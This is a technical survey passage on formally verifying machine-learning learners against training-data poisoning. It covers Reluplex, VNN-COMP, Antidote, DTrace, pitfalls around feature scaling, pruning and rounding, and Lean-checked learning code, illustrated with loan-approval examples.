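When a trained model is verified, the model stays the same and the input varies. In a poisoning certificate, the applicant x stays the same, the training set varies over Δ(T), and the model varies with it. The verifier must therefore analyze the learner, which, depending on the algorithm, sorts borrowers by distance, counts labels, selects splits or repeats update steps.

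### Verifying a trained network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verifies neural networks made of ReLU nodes. A ReLU node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Once we know which nodes have positive sums, the network is a linear formula, and a linear solver can decide whether any input in a given region violates the property being checked.

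Trained networks are difficult to verify because each ReLU node can be active or inactive, and the number of combinations doubles with every node. Katz and colleagues tested 45 prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU nodes and therefore 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations. Reluplex starts from a trial solution that may break the ReLU rule at some nodes, repairs these nodes one at a time, and only occasionally splits the problem into two cases. It proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

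These tools now have an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 11 teams and 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place, and still calls neural network verification an open problem.

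For decision trees, the trained model is far easier to verify than the learner. A tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, so we can check the effect of a small change to an input by listing the leaves it could reach. Verifying the learner behind such a tree with Antidote took about 800 seconds per grayscale image of a digit.

Drews and colleagues took the idea of abstract interpretation from Gehr and colleagues, who had applied it to trained networks. Gehr's group could describe sets of inputs with standard tools such as intervals and zonotopes, but Drews and colleagues needed to describe sets of training sets, so they had to invent the pair ⟨T, n⟩.

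Neither kind of proof replaces the other. A poisoned network or tree ensemble can pass a test-time check. A poisoning certificate covers the applicant only exactly as described, so a slightly higher income could still change the answer.

### Scaling the features

Every step that uses the training table is part of the learner L. If the proof leaves one out, the certificate covers a different procedure from the one the lender runs. Steps that treat each row separately by a fixed rule, such as rounding pixels to black or white, are harmless, because a poisoned row affects only its own result. Min-max scaling is different. It replaces each value v of a feature by

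(v − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the feature's smallest and largest values in the table. A single extreme row can therefore change the distances between all the others.

Suppose an applicant earns $50,000 and has been in his job for 5 years. The lender scales both features and uses the single nearest neighbor. An attacker has added a borrower with an income of $1,020,000.

| Borrower | Income ($1,000) | Years in the job | Label | Distance with the invented row | Distance without it |
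|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 5 | Repaid | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| B | 75 | 5 | Repaid | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| C | 80 | 5 | Repaid | 0.030 | 0.30 |
| D | 50 | 8 | Defaulted | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| E | 20 | 0 | Defaulted | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| F | 120 | 20 | Repaid | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Invented | 1,020 | 10 | Repaid | 1.00 | – |

The invented row is the farthest from the applicant, but it stretches the income range from 100 to 1,000, so differences in income hardly affect the distances. A becomes the nearest neighbor, and the prediction is "repaid". The three rows closest to the applicant are all "repaid", so the deletion test for a fixed k certifies that the prediction withstands any two deletions. But deleting the invented row alone restores the old scale, makes D the nearest neighbor and changes the prediction to "defaulted".

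The nearest-neighbor certificates discussed so far take the distances as given, so none of them covers feature scaling. A lender can avoid this problem by fixing the limits of each feature before seeing the data. If the attacker can only delete rows, a verifier could instead try every possible scale. After at most n deletions, a feature's minimum is one of its n + 1 smallest values and its maximum is one of its n + 1 largest. With two features and up to 10 deletions, the verifier would run the deletion test on at most 11^4, or 14,641, scales. If the attacker can replace rows with arbitrary values, the verifier can't list the possible scales this way.

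Scaling affects other learners less. It doesn't change the order of a feature's values, and it moves midpoints along with the data, so a decision tree makes the same predictions with or without it, and Antidote's certificates remain valid. Ordinary least squares with an intercept also makes the same predictions. Ridge regression and gradient descent generally don't, because the ridge penalty and the size of each gradient step depend on the units. Label flips can't affect min-max scaling.

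### Selecting features and borrowing them

A lender might keep only the 20 of its 100 features that correlate most strongly with repayment. A few flipped labels could swap the 20th feature for the 21st, which would change every distance in a nearest-neighbor model and every weight in a regression. Even the exact least-squares test for label flips would then be wrong, because it assumes the features stay the same.

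None of the certificates for single models covers a separate feature-selection step. Antidote covers the selection inside a tree because it keeps every split that might be chosen. The same approach should work for a separate step. The verifier would bound each feature's correlation, keep every set of features that could be chosen, and require the same prediction from all of them. If many features are nearly tied, there may be too many sets to check.

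Partition ensembles such as Levine and Feizi's can cover both scaling and selection, because their certificates hold however a poisoned row changes the model trained on its part of the data. This works only if the lender does the scaling and selection separately for each model. If the lender scales the whole table first, one row can affect every model, and the certificate no longer holds.

A pretrained feature extractor such as CLIP is a constant in the proof, so none of these certificates covers poison in the extractor's own training data. Including CLIP's training in L would mean verifying a training run on about 5,000 times as many examples as the largest training set in the experiments above.

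### Ties, seeds and early stopping

Ties are the best covered of these details. Antidote follows every possible outcome of a tie, and Jia and colleagues break ties by ranking the examples in advance. The lender's software has to follow such a ranking too. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the result depends on the order of the training data when two neighbors at the same distance are tied for the last vote.

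The definition covers learners that use random seeds if we treat the random numbers as a second input. In *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020) translate a program that makes random choices into a deterministic function of numbers drawn in advance. A learner then has the form L(T, u), where T is the training set and u is the list of random numbers, and the gradient-descent certificates hold for one list u. If the program assigns these numbers to rows by position, poisoning can change which numbers the clean rows get. Assigning them by a hash of each row prevents this, as it does for cross-validation groups.

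The gradient-descent certificates don't cover early stopping, but extending them looks easy. Abstract Gradient Training already bounds the weights after every step, so the verifier could require the same prediction at each step where training might stop. In the example with four borrowers and one flipped label, the interval for θ is positive after each of the first two steps, so the predictions are robust if training stops after either one. After the third step the interval includes 0, so the proof fails if training might stop there.

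### The tree learner in scikit-learn

Drews and colleagues describe their subject as "a formalization of very basic decision-tree learning". A lender is more likely to use scikit-learn, whose tree learner also picks splits greedily by Gini impurity but differs in several details.

| | Antidote's learner | scikit-learn's default |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Fixed limit, 1 to 4 in the experiments | No limit; splits until each leaf has one class or cannot be split |
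| Equally good splits | Any of them | Chosen at random unless the user fixes a seed |
| Equally common classes | Any of them | The first in a fixed order |
| Numbers | Real numbers in the proofs | Features rounded to 32 bits |
| Pruning | None | None, but available as an option |

The two rows about ties cause no trouble. Antidote's proof allows any choice, so it also covers scikit-learn's.

The lack of a depth limit matters more. Antidote already has difficulty at depth 3 or 4, and a tree that splits until every leaf has one class can end up with very small leaves.

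DTrace's proof no longer holds if the tree is pruned. Pruning removes splits that improve the tree too little, which depends on the rows on both sides of the split, but DTrace keeps only the rows on the applicant's side. Suppose the last split on his path separates three defaulters, on his side, from seven borrowers who repaid, lowering the impurity score from 4.2 to 0. If an attacker adds two defaulters to the other side, the split lowers the score only from 5.8 to 3.1. If the lender prunes splits that gain less than 3, the applicant lands in a merged leaf with seven borrowers who repaid and five who defaulted, and the lender approves him. An analysis that ignores pruning would still place him in a leaf with only the three defaulters.

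Rounding is a smaller but more general problem. In 32 bits, an account balance of 20,000,001 becomes 20,000,000, so scikit-learn can't separate borrowers with those two balances, although the learner on paper can. Rounding errors could also make the verifier, Antidote, discard a split that the learner might choose, unless its code rounds the lower ends of its score intervals down and the cutoff up.

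The same problem has come up in test-time verification. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it satisfies the original constraints exactly, as computed by one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that meets the output constraints only to within 10⁻⁴ still earns points but can't overturn a proof.

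A counterexample to poisoning robustness is easier to check than a certificate. The lender can retrain on the altered table with the software he uses and see whether the prediction changes, so only certificates depend on how closely the verified algorithm matches the code.

### Machine-checked learning code

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Some, such as Lean, also let people write software and prove theorems about it in the same language.

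Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, used Lean to build Certigrad, a system that computes gradients for models with random components. They proved that the gradients it samples are correct on average. They illustrated the method with log(1 + e^x), whose derivative is e^x / (1 + e^x). If a programmer writes 1 / (1 + e^x) instead, the proof gets stuck on the claim that the two fractions are equal, which shows what to fix. In Certigrad itself, the proof exposed two mistakes in the code that stores intermediate results for reuse.

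The theorem is about real numbers, whereas the program uses floating-point numbers and an unverified library, Eigen, for matrix operations. The theorem also depends on the axioms being correct. For example, assuming that x/x = 1 without requiring that x is not 0 is enough to prove that 0 = 1. Training with the program took only 7% longer per epoch (one pass through the data) than in TensorFlow, a standard library.

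Certigrad's theorem proves that a program correctly implements the intended mathematics. It doesn't compare training on T with training on T', and the program computes correct gradients for poisoned rows too.

*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2019) verifies a complete but very simple learner. For example, a patient might have a disease if the level of some protein is at or below an unknown threshold. The learner estimates the threshold as the highest level among the training patients who have the disease. The theorem gives the number of training patients needed for the error to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Two standard textbooks prove a closely related result, but their proof is flawed because it assumes that some interval has probability exactly ε, which can be false if many patients share the same level.

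For ε = δ = 0.05, the learner needs 59 patients, since 0.95^59 is just below 0.05. The formula printed in the paper gives 58, apparently because it kept the Lean code's convention that a list with parameter n has n + 1 entries. Lean checks the formal statement, but a person still has to translate it correctly.

The theorem assumes independent patients with correct labels, and poisoning violates that assumption. Suppose the diseased patients have levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attacker adds a fifth with a level of 40. The learner now diagnoses everyone up to 40. A theorem about poisoning would be easy to prove for this learner. A "diseased" prediction at level x is robust to n deletions exactly when at least n + 1 diseased training patients have levels of x or higher. With these five patients, the prediction at 3 is robust to two deletions, and the prediction at 10 to none. "Healthy" predictions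 are robust to any number of deletions, because deletions can only lower the threshold.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) extends machine-checked error bounds to much broader classes of models. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) put training, differentiation and interval bounds on trained networks into one Lean framework. They prove that the gradient computation is correct for the operations they support, but the proof does not cover the fast code for graphics processors. They also warn that if a certificate assumes the wrong preprocessing, its proof is valid but applies to a different computation.

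Abstract Gradient Training also consists mainly of interval bounds and training loops, so a machine-checked poisoning certificate looks feasible. It would be useful because a check in Lean would have exposed errors like those in the NP-completeness proof for label flips and the nearest-neighbor algorithm for wrong labels.

### Certificates in daily use

Katz and colleagues could prove a property of an aircraft network once, before anyone used it, but most poisoning certificates cover only one applicant. At 800 seconds per applicant, one machine could run Antidote on about 108 applicants a day. At 0.04 seconds per applicant, it could run the exact test for least squares on about two million.

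The lender also needs the training table whenever he certifies a new prediction. Nearest neighbors already needs the table to make predictions, but a lender who uses a tree or a linear model could otherwise send the model to a branch office and lock the customer records away. Abstract Gradient Training and the box method for least squares are exceptions, because their bounds on the weights hold for every applicant.

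New data invalidates old certificates, because a new row can change any prediction. But if the lender removes one row at a customer's request, a certificate at a budget of 10 becomes a certificate at a budget of 9 with no further computation, because every table within nine deletions of the new table is within ten deletions of the old one.

### Whether to change the learner

Drews and colleagues stress that they verify a learner without changing it, whereas most related work builds a different, more robust one. A lender that already has a model can therefore check decisions it has already made, without giving up accuracy. If an exact method shows that a prediction is fragile, that result applies to the system the lender actually uses.

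Choosing a learner that is easy to verify can be worthwhile because small sacrifices can make a large difference. Rounding the digit images to black and white lowers a depth-3 tree's accuracy only from 98.3% to 97.8%, but it lets Antidote finish in about half a minute, when it had always timed out before. Setting scaling limits in advance and assigning rows to groups by hash require even smaller sacrifices.

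The share of certified predictions is a poor measure on its own, because a learner that ignores its data and always predicts "repaid" would get a certificate for every applicant. Certified accuracy is the better measure for a lender choosing a new model, since it also requires the predictions to be correct.
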